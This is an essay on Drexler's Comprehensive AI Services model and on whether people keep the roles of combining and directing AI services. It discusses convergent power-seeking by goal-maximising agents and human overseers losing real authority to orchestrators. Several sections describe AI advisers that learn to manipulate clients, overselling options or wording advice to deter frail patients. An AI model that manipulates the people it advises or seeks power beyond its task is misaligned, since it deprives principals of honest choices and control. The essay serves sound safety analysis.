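# Comprehensive AI Services and the Human Role of Combining and Directing Them

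## What the comprehensive AI services model says

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could match and then exceed people at every kind of task without any single machine in charge of the whole. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his earlier work on nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, general ability belongs to a growing collection of AI services. Each service does a limited job for somebody, and some build new services.

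Drexler wrote for people who worried about advanced AI. Most of them pictured a different kind of AI from the one he described, so this section starts with the kind they pictured.

### The single self-improving agent

The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and colleague of Drexler's, examined the dangers in *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the AI safety literature adopted a version in which the whole process consists of one system improving itself. Such a system is usually called an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence".

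In rational choice theory, such an agent assigns every possible outcome o a utility U(o) and picks the action a with the highest expected utility, the sum over all outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anything whose choices meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it worked this way. Meeting the conditions is harmless in itself. Drexler points out that a system that never acts meets them, as does one that acts only once. The danger arises when U covers the whole world and the indefinite future, because then almost any goal gives the agent a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and make itself more intelligent. Writers on AI risk call these convergent instrumental goals because they help with nearly any other goal, so very different agents would share them.

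Drexler disputes the assumption that advanced AI has to be a goal-maximising agent. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) traced this assumption to early theorists who had no advanced AI to study. They started with the intelligent actors they knew, human beings, and abstracted from them until only a goal-maximising agent remained. By 2018 there were real systems to study, and Drexler based most of his model on the observations that these systems come out of research and development and that they perform tasks.

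### What counts as a service

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. In a summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service more narrowly, as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task using bounded resources and time.

The safety argument depends mostly on the bounds. Suppose a system's job ends when it delivers an answer. Staying switched on afterward or acquiring more computers than the job needs would not improve that answer, so the system lacks the usual reasons to seek power. Shah notes that such subgoals could still be useful if they helped with the task before the bound. In principle, selection among designs also discourages power-seeking, since developers who want quality at low cost will discard systems that spend computation on anything else.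 Drexler also relies on Bostrom's own thesis that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which goals it can have. If that is right, a highly intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal.

An autonomous AI system that acts for no outside client falls outside the definition of a service. Drexler thinks the language of goals and utility suits such a system better.

Services can also contain other services. A self-driving car gives its passenger a ride, and inside the car separate components provide perception, planning and guidance to one another. Drexler expects high-level services in general to work this way, each serving its client while being a client of narrower services.

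### Translation: wide knowledge, small job

Drexler uses machine translation to show that a system with a bounded task can be intelligent and know a great deal about the world without becoming an agent. A translator takes text in one language and returns text in another, and its task is then finished. Yet to translate a chemistry textbook well it must know chemistry, and to translate a novel well it must understand human motives. Developers therefore always have a reason to add more knowledge, but doing so does not expand the translator's task.

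Drexler cites as evidence a neural translation system that Google engineers trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. They then trained a single network, with 278 million adjustable parameters, to handle twelve language pairs about as well as systems built for one pair each. Inside the network, sentences with the same meaning were close together whatever their language, which Drexler reads as a representation of meaning largely independent of any language. The training examples, the scoring rule and the limits on computing power determined the task, without anyone supplying a formal definition of translation.

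Drexler calls it an open question which other tasks are like this example. He also warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if an autonomous corporation applied it to unconstrained profit-making. The example shows that a system can have wide knowledge without wide aims. It is much weaker evidence about a job like running a company, where the output is a long series of actions in the world and each depends on how the last one went.

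Shah has a related doubt. Drexler emphasizes that a finished system can apply a skill without learning anything further. Shah thinks this argument doesn't address the systems that worry people, which typically keep learning or planning while in use.

### The service of making services

A collection of narrow services, however large, would not amount to general intelligence, because there would always be some task that none of them covers. Drexler solves this by treating the development of new services as another task that services can perform. When a client asks for something new, development services work out what the client wants, propose a design, and either train a new system or combine existing ones. They then test the result, monitor it in use and upgrade it. The collection as a whole can therefore take on any task, even if no single service can, which is why the model is called "comprehensive"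 where others would say "general".

The same move gives Drexler an intelligence explosion with no self-improving agent in it. His argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research, bit by bit.

The first premise is a hypothesis, and the whole model depends on it, but most people who fear an AGI agent already accept it. As automation spreads, research speeds up and produces better algorithms and training methods, which are then used to improve the services that do the research. Shah calls this recursive technological improvement, to distinguish it from recursive self-improvement. Drexler could point to early cases from 2017, in which machine-learning systems searched for neural-network designs and training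 rules and found better ones than people had. People still had to define the search space, and he expected research to depend on such human insight for some time.

In this arrangement, development stays separate from use. A self-driving car, for example, does not redesign itself on the road. A development centre collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. Each released version stays fixed, so testers can examine the same system that customers will run. An AGI agent, by contrast, develops itself while in use. Nobody can test it once and rely on the result, because it may have rewritten itself since.

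### Agents as products

The comprehensive AI services model does not rule out agents. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal, and a general agent does so across many domains. Drexler concedes that the word "agent" has no precise boundary. His test is whether a system is best thought of as directed toward goals, planning, and interacting with the world. An autonomous car passes that test, and he expects people to want many more systems that do.

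In Drexler's model, developers build agents for particular jobs, just as they build translators, and the research that produces these agents doesn't need an agent at its centre. Developers could also build a general, self-modifying agent, but Drexler thinks it would offer its owners nothing compelling that the services did not already provide.

Drexler also denies that many services working together must amount to one big agent. A client can consult competing providers, or have one system propose a plan and another criticise it, which isn't possible with a single agent. He does not claim that this arrangement is safe. Someone could assemble a dangerous agent from services, and mature services would make that easier. Agent-like behaviour could also emerge from a combination of services that nobody designed to have it.

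Shah accepts that services will probably come first but disputes what happens next. He observes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end (one network from raw input to final output) beat systems whose structure people had designed. He expects a single general agent to outperform the collection of services at most tasks once somebody can build one. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked in reply to the summary why somebody wouldn't cobble such an agent together from services as soon as they could. Neither objection rules out a workable world of services. Both concern what people will find worth building, which the argument from translation doesn't help predict.

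### A forecast that is also advice

In the fourth section of the report, Drexler says the model both predicts how AI will develop and recommends how it should. He argues that AI already advances through increasingly automated research, that the products already perform tasks for users, and that this pattern can scale to superhuman ability. He recommends that developers keep to the pattern on purpose, since it avoids the risks of a self-modifying agent. He considers it fortunate that the prediction and the recommendation match, because people will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits how AI is already developing.

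The CAIS model both predicts that developers will reach general capability through services and recommends that they do so. If services are the easiest way to get there, developers give up nothing by following the recommendation. If general agents turn out to be cheaper or better, the prediction is wrong. The recommendation might still be good, but developers would have to give something up to follow it and trust competitors to do the same. A reader can therefore accept the recommendation and doubt the prediction, and many of the disagreements over CAIS are easier to follow once one asks which of the two is in dispute.

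Drexler made his prediction when AI consisted mostly of separate systems for separate jobs, such as translating, recognising faces or playing Go. He wrote the text as a series of Google Docs, which he released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Tobias Baumann summarised an early version in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2017), and Oxford's research archive dates the publication of *Reframing superintelligence* to 1 January 2019. Large language models, which can do many kinds of work in response to a typed request, became common only afterwards.

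### Combining and deciding

Drexler discusses the standard example of telling a superintelligent machine to cure cancer. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, had warned that such an instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody needs to assign curing cancer as a single task. Biomedical research consists of experiments, data analysis, project management, funding decisions, clinical practice and regulation. Different systems could take on different parts of this work, with people overseeing the parts where harm could occur.

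Even if no single machine does everything, someone or something still has to split the goal into tasks, choose services for them, pass information between the services and combine the results. This work is called integration, and an AI model that does it by assigning work to other models and tools is called an orchestrator. CAIS doesn't rule out orchestrators, and Drexler writes that some service providers will coordinate others.

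Deciding what the work is for is separate from combining the services. The principal, such as a patient or a health ministry, is the party the work is for, who sets its goals and can change or stop it. A party that both combines the services and sets their goals is an integrating principal. A scientist who chooses and connects her own tools to pursue her own question is a good example.

It is less clear whether people will keep the role of combining and directing AI services. Drexler distinguishes participating in a process from guiding it (setting its objectives) and monitoring it (watching it in order to intervene), and he argues that senior decision makers will hold on to strategic choices. But they might keep formal authority, the right to decide, while losing real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Much also depends on how long a task an AI system can complete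 unaided. Researchers express this as a time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

In his preface, Drexler suggests that what AI systems might choose to do is a relatively tractable problem, and that the harder questions concern what people will choose to do with their new capabilities. This assumes that people will be the ones choosing. Who will combine services and decide what they are for once services can perform nearly every task, including finding and connecting other services?

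## Combining services and directing them are different roles

People could lose the job of combining services and still decide what the services are for. A homeowner who wants a new kitchen usually hires a general contractor. The contractor hires the tradespeople and coordinates their work, while the homeowner decides what sort of kitchen it will be. She could replace the contractor with another, or in principle with software, and still direct the project.

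The contractor does the integration. In a kitchen the work goes like this, and it ends with somebody accepting the result:

1. Decompose the goal. "A kitchen we can eat in" becomes demolition, wiring, plumbing, plastering and cabinets, in an order that works.
2. Select a service for each task, which here means an electrician, a plumber and so on.
3. Pass context between them. The electrician has to know where the cooker will stand.
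4. Reconcile the outputs. The cabinets turn out two centimetres too wide for the plastered wall, and one or the other has to change.
5. Accept the result, by declaring the work finished and good enough.

The homeowner's role is a set of powers. She decides what she wants done and how much she is willing to spend. When the contractor offers two layouts, she chooses between them. She can revise the plan halfway through because she would rather keep the old window, and she can stop the work. She still holds these powers even if she goes weeks without using them.

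Both the contractor and the homeowner have a part in accepting the result. The contractor can check that the sockets work and the wiring is legal, but only the homeowner can tell whether this is the kitchen she wanted. If he approves it on both counts, she loses a chance to object. She can also lose one earlier, because making two outputs fit together sometimes means giving up part of what she asked for, and he may make that choice without asking her.

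### Services that coordinate other services

In the CAIS model, AI services can also do the contractor's job, since some services coordinate others. Drexler writes that a fully developed collection of services would include one that coordinates all the others and presents them through a single seamless interface. To its users, the collection could look much like the obedient AGI agent that other writers had imagined.

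He reasons from human organizations. A company can do things that no individual can because it divides the work among people who have learned different things. Managing across those specialties is itself a specialty. The person who coordinates the chemists, accountants and engineers at a chemical plant needs only a little of what each of them knows. If services can eventually perform every specialty, they can also perform management.

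Drexler cites a 2017 machine-translation network as a small working example of one component managing others. Its managerial component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts", small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts start with the same structure and specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. Drexler credits this arrangement with a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. This management is limited, though, because the developers had already fixed the task and the scoring rule.

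Drexler's sketch of an engineering design service is more ambitious. One component converses with the client, who can use words, sketches and gestures, and produces an informal description of what to build. Another turns that description into technical specifications. The core of the system then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, while a shared library stores earlier designs for reuse. AI also helps screen the results. The service does nearly all the integration itself. The client explains what she wants and reacts to what comes back, which Drexler considers part of good design work rather than an obstacle to it.

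Drexler thinks AI systems could also take over managing biomedical research. People would still oversee the research, however well or badly they could coordinate it themselves, partly because laws and institutional rules usually require human oversight.

### How a task finds its service

Drexler describes the selection of services in much more detail than the rest of integration. He starts with a fact about neural networks, which is that they turn whatever they handle (an image, a sentence, a molecule, a product for sale) into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can treat the list as a point in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions. After successful training, similar things are near each other in that space. Drexler suggests giving tasks and services positions in a shared space and looking for the services nearest to each task:

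1. Developers train the components that request services together with the components that provide them, so that both use the same space. A position encodes the kind of task, the subject area, the form of the output and conditions such as how quickly the answer must arrive.
2. The system computes a point for each service in advance. This is the service's key.
3. When a task arrives, the system converts it into a point as well, called the query.
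4. The system measures how close the query is to the keys and retrieves the nearest ones.
5. It applies any requirements that distance captures badly, then hands the task to a service that meets them.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query q and a key k, it equals q · k / (|q| |k|), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and, in a space with many dimensions, close to 0 for two vectors picked at random. In a two-dimensional toy example, a request to find the pedestrians in a photograph has the query (0.8, 0.6), a service for street scenes has the key (0.6, 0.8), and a service for legal translation has the key (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarities are 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for street scenes and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for legal translation.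 The request goes to the street-scene service.

Such a search can be fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million points in milliseconds on a single processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers.

Sometimes no existing service fits a new task. Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover the space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services, and such a task falls into a gap between them. Developers may be able to adapt the nearest service with further training. Otherwise the task goes to services that build new services, which cover a much wider range of tasks but are slow and resource-intensive on first use. The last resort is systems that carry out AI research and development more broadly.

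Drexler is more confident in the picture than in the mechanism, and he says the picture would still be useful if another way of matching tasks to services turned out to be better. His evidence is that lookups of this kind already work inside neural networks and in online shops. But a lookup needs a task to start from, and Drexler leaves splitting a goal into tasks and fitting the results together to coordinating services that he describes only in general terms. The lookup doesn't choose the goal either, so if the request is for the wrong thing, it will still find the best available service for that request.

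### Scott Alexander's reading

*Book Review* (2019), Slate Star Codex Abridged's reprint of the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the report, describes several AI research services, each good at certain problems, and human researchers who still have to apply the insights and build something new. Alexander allowed that one could in theory automate every part of AI research, but he thought this would be "a weird idiosyncratic project" and nobody's first choice.

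In Drexler's model, AI eventually automates all AI research, so people would not remain its integrators by default. Alexander's reading fits only the near term, and even there Drexler expects automation to speed up the work of testing people's ideas and integrating them with existing components. Drexler also warns that too much attention to full automation, which he considers relatively distant, would distract from what partial automation can do sooner. A reader might easily take that emphasis to mean that the human assembler is a permanent part of the model.

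### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler responds to the worry that as research is automated, competition might push people out of AI development because they are slow, and safety might be lost as a result. His answer depends on the difference between participating in development, guiding it and monitoring it.

Participation happens inside the research loop, where the work may have to wait for a person to finish. Guidance includes setting objectives and assessing results, for example by testing how well new components perform in applications and directing resources toward the useful ones. Monitoring covers the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of what the research produces. In a kitchen renovation, the contractor participates, while the homeowner guides the work and also monitors it when she stops by in the evening to look behind the plasterboard.

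Drexler argues that only human participation has to slow the loop down. People can guide and monitor the loop from outside, so developers could automate all the participation and keep people in the other two roles without losing speed. This is a good argument as long as people can assess results about as fast as they arrive. If a system produces more in a day than its overseers can evaluate in a month, they will have to slow it down, look at a sample, or let other services evaluate the output.

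Drexler limits this argument to basic AI research, meaning work on algorithms, training methods and tools that feed into further research and need not affect anything outside it. He excludes applications that act on the world, remarking only that many of them will need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. The argument therefore doesn't show that people could direct a hospital or an army from outside the loop without drawbacks. A bad result in basic research can stay on a server until someone examines it, but an application may have given a patient a drug before anyone checks the decision.

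For applications, Drexler instead argues that a product made without human guidance probably won't be what the client wanted. He expects services to help with that guidance by predicting what people would approve of. When a service can't confidently predict the answer but predicts that people will care about it, it can consult them. This saves a lot of human attention, but it also means that software determines which choices reach the principal, and she can't use her powers over the rest.

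### Three harder cases

Even a homeowner renovating her kitchen can't judge the wiring herself, so she depends on a building inspector or a second contractor. Once the walls are open, changing the plan becomes expensive, and she has to rely on her contractor to tell her how expensive. She keeps the right to revise the plan, but it becomes less useful every week. Because she will use the finished kitchen every day, she will find many of the mistakes, though perhaps too late.

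A company's board and its chief executive are harder to sort into the two roles. The chief executive combines the work of the departments, but she usually also proposes the strategy, so many of the company's goals were her ideas. The board approves the largest plans and can dismiss her, which makes it her principal. But the directors are supposed to serve the shareholders. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), an essay on how the parts of an agent can belong to different systems, treats the company as a passive actor whose goal is shareholder value, and the board as its planner. The board is therefore both the chief executive's principal and a planner for someone else's goal.

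An owner can end up in a position like the shareholders' by delegating gradually. On the blog Bayesian Investor, the writer imagines founding a company, Peter's Paleo Pizza, and telling his cooks to follow his recipe exactly. He can control every policy until he has a few hundred employees, though by then it takes most of his attention. With thousands, he needs staff who can decide for themselves how to balance taste against health, and he limits their spending on long-term development. To build an even larger empire, he stops managing and invests in many companies, favouring those that maximise the value of their future profits.

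He obviously hands over integration along the way, but his instructions also change, from a recipe to a balance of aims and then to a financial return. Each version leaves more of the goals for someone else to decide. At the last stage he still has the formal powers of a principal, including the power to sell, but he no longer decides much about pizza.

In the third case, a potter types one sentence asking for a website to sell her mugs. A system splits up the job, finds the services, connects the payments and checks that the pages load. The potter chose the goal and can change her mind or take the site down, so she is the principal and the system is an orchestrator. But the system also chose the returns policy and what happens to her customers' addresses, and she may never learn that there were other options.

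Drexler's design service would handle this with defaults, including the features people normally want, dropping the options they would normally object to, and asking the client about the rest. That is probably fine for a mug shop, since a sensible default is often what the potter would have picked. But Drexler concedes that although it may be fairly easy to describe what people approve of in a self-driving car, doing so may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A health minister who types one sentence about shortening waiting lists has left out nearly everything that voters will argue about. Even if the system predicts her preferences correctly, she hasn't decided anything beyond that sentence.

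All three people (or bodies) count as principals, so the label alone isn't very informative. The more important questions are how much of the goal they specified and whether they would notice a wrong result in time to do something about it.

In chess, people lost their place in the work without losing any say over its purpose. Bayesian Investor describes about a decade in which teams of people and computers fitted the services model fairly well, after which the human became mostly a liability. The human partner had never supplied the goal, which was to win. The writer suspects, though, that people whose job was to keep individual decisions in line with human wishes would also make enough mistakes that others would want to replace them with an AI that seemed to share those wishes.

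### Can planning be separated from having goals?

If people are to keep the principal's role while machines integrate services, the machines must be able to plan toward a goal without having goals of their own. *Decomposing Agency* examines whether that makes sense. owencb divides an agent into four features: goals (a cup of tea), the capacity to act (hands and legs), situational awareness (knowing where the kettle is) and planning capacity (working out that it should go downstairs and switch the kettle on). A person has all four, but familiar arrangements divide them between people. A coach supplies plans for a client who has the other three. A web designer working to a brief supplies the skill and detailed planning, while the employer keeps the goal and the wider understanding of why the job is worth doing.

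On this view, planning capacity is something like a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns an action that would help. The planner doesn't need to care about the goal. For example, people who want better locks can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it.

A more troubling example in the essay is a doctor who tries to follow the wishes of a patient in a coma, or an executor who does the same for someone who has died. The ends still come from the patient or the dead person, but neither can revise them, choose among options or stop anything. Neither is therefore a principal in the full sense, however faithfully someone carries out their wishes. The essay adds that much discussion of well-behaved superintelligence seems to assume a similar arrangement, in which humanity could get what it wanted without being in charge.

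Whether developers can build strong planners that have no aims of their own is a separate question. The essay allows that general planning ability may be hard to create without introducing some goal-directed element, and that developers might add hidden aims on purpose. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* raised a more practical objection, that capable agents make plans to improve their own understanding, which ties their knowledge to their goals. The commenter therefore expected parts from different sources to work less well together than parts that developed together, and saw bureaucracies as evidence of this.

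Alexander had a similar doubt about Drexler's report. Intelligent creatures constantly decide what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek, and he wondered whether systems that do this as agents would eventually outperform systems that don't. Nobody in these exchanges measured what is lost by keeping the parts separate. About a year later, one of the essay's authors wrote that it contained far more questions than answers, and reported no great progress on them since.

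The planning function takes a finished goal as its input, but people seldom have one. The homeowner may discover how much she cares about the morning light only when she sees a plan that blocks it. Drexler's design service allows for this by having the client and system refine the objectives together over several rounds. The client can leave all the planning to the system, but she has to see enough of the plans to find out what she wants.

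## Drexler's argument that people will keep strategic decisions

If a client leaves the integration to software, whether she keeps setting the goals herself depends partly on how much she loses by doing so. If organisations that let AI systems choose their plans do better than organisations run by people, competition could push people out of the principal's role as well as the contractor's. Drexler argues in section 27 of his report that people will keep the most important decisions.

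Drexler concedes that when AI systems make better decisions than people, counting both speed and quality, competition will drive people to let the systems decide. But he argues that high-level strategy is different.

### The argument in five premises

Drexler wrote the argument as continuous prose. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Speed is often critical in tactical decisions, while in strategic decisions quality matters more than speed.
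2. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest several excellent options and leave the choice to people.
3. Surprises that call for rethinking a whole strategy at superhuman speed will be rare.
4. People can approve a strategy in advance that allows for very fast responses.
5. "Absent high confidence" that AI systems will consistently choose in line with human preferences, handing over higher and higher decisions adds risk and brings less and less benefit.

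Drexler concludes that senior decision makers will choose to keep their authority, and that doing so won't necessarily make them less competitive. The first four premises concern competitiveness, and only the fifth gives leaders a reason to want to keep their authority.

Drexler's examples of tactical decisions include steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles and high-frequency trading. A trader who insisted on approving each order would lose money to faster software. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

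### When the tempo rises

The first premise is close to true by definition because high-level strategic plans, as Drexler describes them, guide actions over a long period, so there is usually time to think about them. But the definition doesn't determine how many decisions will count as strategic.

Suppose a supermarket chain reviews its prices every quarter, and a competitor installs software that resets prices every hour. The quarterly review becomes nearly useless, and the chain has to let its own software set prices. Its directors no longer choose prices themselves, but they can still set rules for the software, such as a minimum margin or a ban on raising the price of bottled water during a flood. How much they have lost depends on how much of what they cared about can be written as rules.

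People can keep a decision as long as they can make it before the opportunity passes. AI advisers shorten the time people need by gathering the facts and preparing the options, but somebody still has to read the options and perhaps argue about them with colleagues. If there isn't time for that, people can't keep the decision, however much is at stake. For example, Drexler lists launching defensive missiles as a tactical decision, even though a mistaken launch could matter more than most five-year plans.

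Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the prospect of a century of technological progress in a few years, with consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession. If "a few years" means five, change comes twenty times as fast, and a strategy that used to last five years lasts three months. A chief executive with excellent advisers can probably rethink her strategy in three months, so the first premise could still hold. Treaty negotiations and most legislation take longer, so a company's directors could keep making strategic decisions at this pace while a parliament could lose that role.

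Drexler returned to the subject in 2023 with what he calls the open-agency model. In it, several AI models propose plans, people choose among them with the help of independent evaluations, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks that individual people already do by making quick decisions, like driving a car. The open-agency model is best suited to work like building a factory or developing a drug. This division is sensible for today's tasks, but it is based on how people do them now. If AI cuts the time it takes to develop a drug from ten years to ten weeks, the decisions involved will have to come faster too.

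Competition could also directly pressure people to give up strategic decisions. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a proposed national strategy for superintelligence, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that a country or company whose rivals use superintelligence may have to use it too or lose. He asks whether anyone could hold back if everyone else fully unleashed it. Drexler would presumably agree that they have to use it, since the leaders he describes use superintelligent systems for nearly everything except the final choice. The two disagree about whether keeping that choice is a serious handicap. Drexler gives reasons to think the handicap is small but doesn't estimate its size.

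### Surprises and standing orders

Drexler hedges the third premise. He writes that surprises demanding superhumanly fast strategic rethinking seem unlikely to be common, particularly if decision makers have already made effective use of superintelligent strategic advice. To meet that condition, they must use the advice before the surprises occur. Forethought recommends starting to build and test AI tools for decision-making advice now, so that they are in wide use by the time an intelligence explosion is underway. This recommendation would be unnecessary if the tools were sure to be adopted in time anyway.

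Another difficulty is that opponents cause some surprises on purpose. If both sides in a conflict have superb advisers, each adviser will look for moves the other side hasn't foreseen. So although better advice makes floods and market crashes less surprising, it isn't obvious whether it makes surprise attacks more or less frequent.

Drexler supports the fourth premise with the example of American nuclear strategy. Planners have revised it over years and decades, and it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. Slow deliberation and fast response are clearly compatible in this case. But the planners could prepare because they knew what they were preparing for, and there would be no such plan for an event that nobody foresaw.

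Drexler has two suggestions for such cases. A decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick, gut choice. This will do little harm if every option is excellent, but it offers little protection if some are not. Alternatively, people could approve strategies that explicitly allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. But the more flexibility they allow, the more the AI system decides when those circumstances arise. A health minister who authorises "whatever keeps the hospitals open" during an epidemic may have authorised closing schools and rationing beds without considering either.

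Drexler also points out that people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so adopting one need not be a lasting commitment. This argument applies less well to going to war or publishing the design of a dangerous virus than to setting a hospital budget, because their effects are harder to reverse.

### Offering options instead of deciding

The second premise seems right as a claim about ability, since a system that can find the best plan can also list the runners-up. Drexler adds that the system doesn't need a formula for what people want, because it can use Pareto criteria to drop any plan that is no better than some other plan on any count and worse on at least one.

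Suppose the health minister wants shorter waiting lists. One plan is cheap and slow, another is fast and expensive, and a third is fast and cheap but closes rural clinics. The system keeps all three as options because each is better than the others in some way. It discards a fourth plan that is as slow as the first, as expensive as the second, and also closes the clinics. The system can do this without information about how the minister weighs money against rural clinics.

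Choosing among options that someone else wrote may not give people real control. At a minimum, the options have to be described honestly. An adviser good enough to plan a health service would probably also be good at getting the minister to pick the plan it favoured. Drexler addresses this problem in section 25 of the report.

### Results, and results given acceptance

Bostrom uses "oracle" for an AI system that answers questions and leaves action to others. Some writers have suggested that oracles would be safer than agents. Drexler replies that the distinction can be unclear, since an oracle inevitably affects the world through its clients' actions. He looks instead at how developers score the oracle's advice when they optimise it.

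Developers might score an AI adviser by the results its advice produces. Advice that a client ignores produces no results, so this scoring rewards the adviser for persuading the client. Drexler expects that such an adviser would at least distort its account of costs, benefits and risks. Developers could instead score the advice by the results it would produce *if the client accepted it*.

The two scores can favour different advice. Suppose an adviser can either honestly recommend option A, which is worth 10 to the client but which clients accept only half the time, or oversell option B, which is worth 8 and which clients accept 90% of the time. Refusing is worth 0.

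- Scored by results, A gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the adviser recommends B.
- Scored by results given acceptance, A gets 10 and B gets 8, so the adviser recommends A.

If p is the chance that the client accepts an option and V is its value to her, the first adviser maximises p × V (because refusal is worth 0) and the second maximises V. Raising A's acceptance rate from 50% to 60% adds a point to the first adviser's score, whether a lie or a clearer explanation achieves it, but adds nothing to the second adviser's score, which doesn't include p. Drexler, who doesn't claim that the point is new, says that the expected value of an outcome, conditioned on an action, does not depend on the probability of the action.

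In the example, clients of the manipulative adviser do better on average, with 7.2 against 5, so a ministry that compared advisers only by their results would hire the manipulative one. One could answer that people who turn down A may have reasons that the adviser's valuation omits, in which case their refusals aren't really losses. Or one could say that being able to refuse on honest information is worth the 2.2 points. The second answer accepts that honesty can lead to worse average results, and in a competitive market somebody has to bear that loss.

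Drexler's statement holds for a single client in fixed circumstances, but developers would probably train an adviser on many clients and see results only for those who took its advice. Suppose an operation has a benefit of 10 for fit patients and 2 for frail ones, with equal numbers of each. If everybody accepts, the average benefit is 6. An adviser could raise the average among those who accept to 10 by wording its recommendation to frighten off the frail patients. This would improve its score by influencing people's choices, which the method was supposed to make pointless, and the frail patients would lose a benefit of 2. Developers can avoid this and preserve the distinction by scoring each recommendation on its estimated effect on that particular patient if she followed it.

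Even a perfectly neutral adviser may offer bad options. Some plans meet the stated objective in a perverse way, and Drexler notes that avoiding them depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. Leaving the client free to choose doesn't help if the adviser has missed the options' flaws.

### What customers buy

Developers could build advisers with no incentive to manipulate, but Drexler is pessimistic about whether anyone will buy them. He writes that if several developers compete and their success is measured by demand, the incentives are perverse, because the most appealing advice will often be harmful. He compares such advice to news stories that maximise attention and are often false, and elsewhere in the report to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health.

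Suppose there is also an option C, which is worth −2 to the client but sounds so good that 95% of clients accept it. An adviser scored by results would rank C last, with an expected value of −1.9, and so would an adviser scored by results given acceptance. An adviser scored only by how often clients accept would rank it first. Selection for popularity can therefore produce worse advice than the manipulative optimiser that Drexler set out to avoid, because that optimiser's score at least depended on whether the advice worked.

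Drexler expects that, without effective counter-pressures, competition will often favour AI systems that strongly manipulate human choices, "as it already does". He thinks the leading concern will be people who use AI to deceive on a huge scale for profit and power. Effective countermeasures, he thinks, will probably themselves require AI-enabled communication that influences large audiences.

This caveat weakens section 27 more than a reader of that section alone would guess. Drexler says there that proposals "need not be optimized to induce particular choices" and cites section 25 for support. But section 25 supports only the claim that honest advisers are possible, and the second premise requires that leaders actually have them. A government or large company may buy advice more carefully than the general public does, since it can hire competing advisers and pay one to find fault with another,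 but senior decision makers also like to hear that their plans are good.

### Ngo's chief executive

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded to the model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. His overall objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

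Ngo applied this to the human role with the example of a chief executive. One AI system gives her strategic advice that she can't improve on, and another carries it out better than she could. Ngo argued that there would then be no reason to keep her. He expected companies to merge their narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

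In reply to Ngo, Shah, who had also summarized the report, agreed about decisions that need quick responses, such as those in surgery or war. But he weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all other important decisions, at least until problems like cancer and global poverty had been solved. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, whose directions he almost always follows after checking that they don't send him down a closed road. Such a check needn't slow a company much, because the AI adviser does most of the analysis.

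Ngo answered that being "in the loop" in this sense is irrelevant, because the AI acts freely and the person can only stop it. He compared the AI to today's chief executive and the person to today's board. Shah replied that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

The map comparison favours Shah more than it should, because a driver chooses her own destination and uses the map only to get there. A chief executive takes strategic advice partly to find out what the company's goals should be, so if she always follows it, the adviser has chosen those goals as well as how to reach them.

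However, Ngo's example is unusually favorable to his argument. Shareholders mostly want returns, so they would lose little if a chief executive's own values played no part in the decisions. By contrast, a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may have no medical knowledge to add, but an adviser can't give her good advice without knowing which she prefers.

The example also shows a gap in Drexler's conclusion. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps because they have lost the trust of more powerful people. A chief executive whose board replaces her with software fits that exception, because the board makes the decision even if she intends to keep her authority. The argument therefore holds only for whoever is at the top of the chain, since people below keep their authority only as long as their superiors find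 them useful.

Ngo also objected that an overseer combining many services to do new and arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world. He thought it would probably also have to work over arbitrarily long periods, since it would have to carry out complex plans and monitor them. That would remove the time limit that was supposed to keep services safe. If such an overseer had goals, it could use the other services to achieve them.

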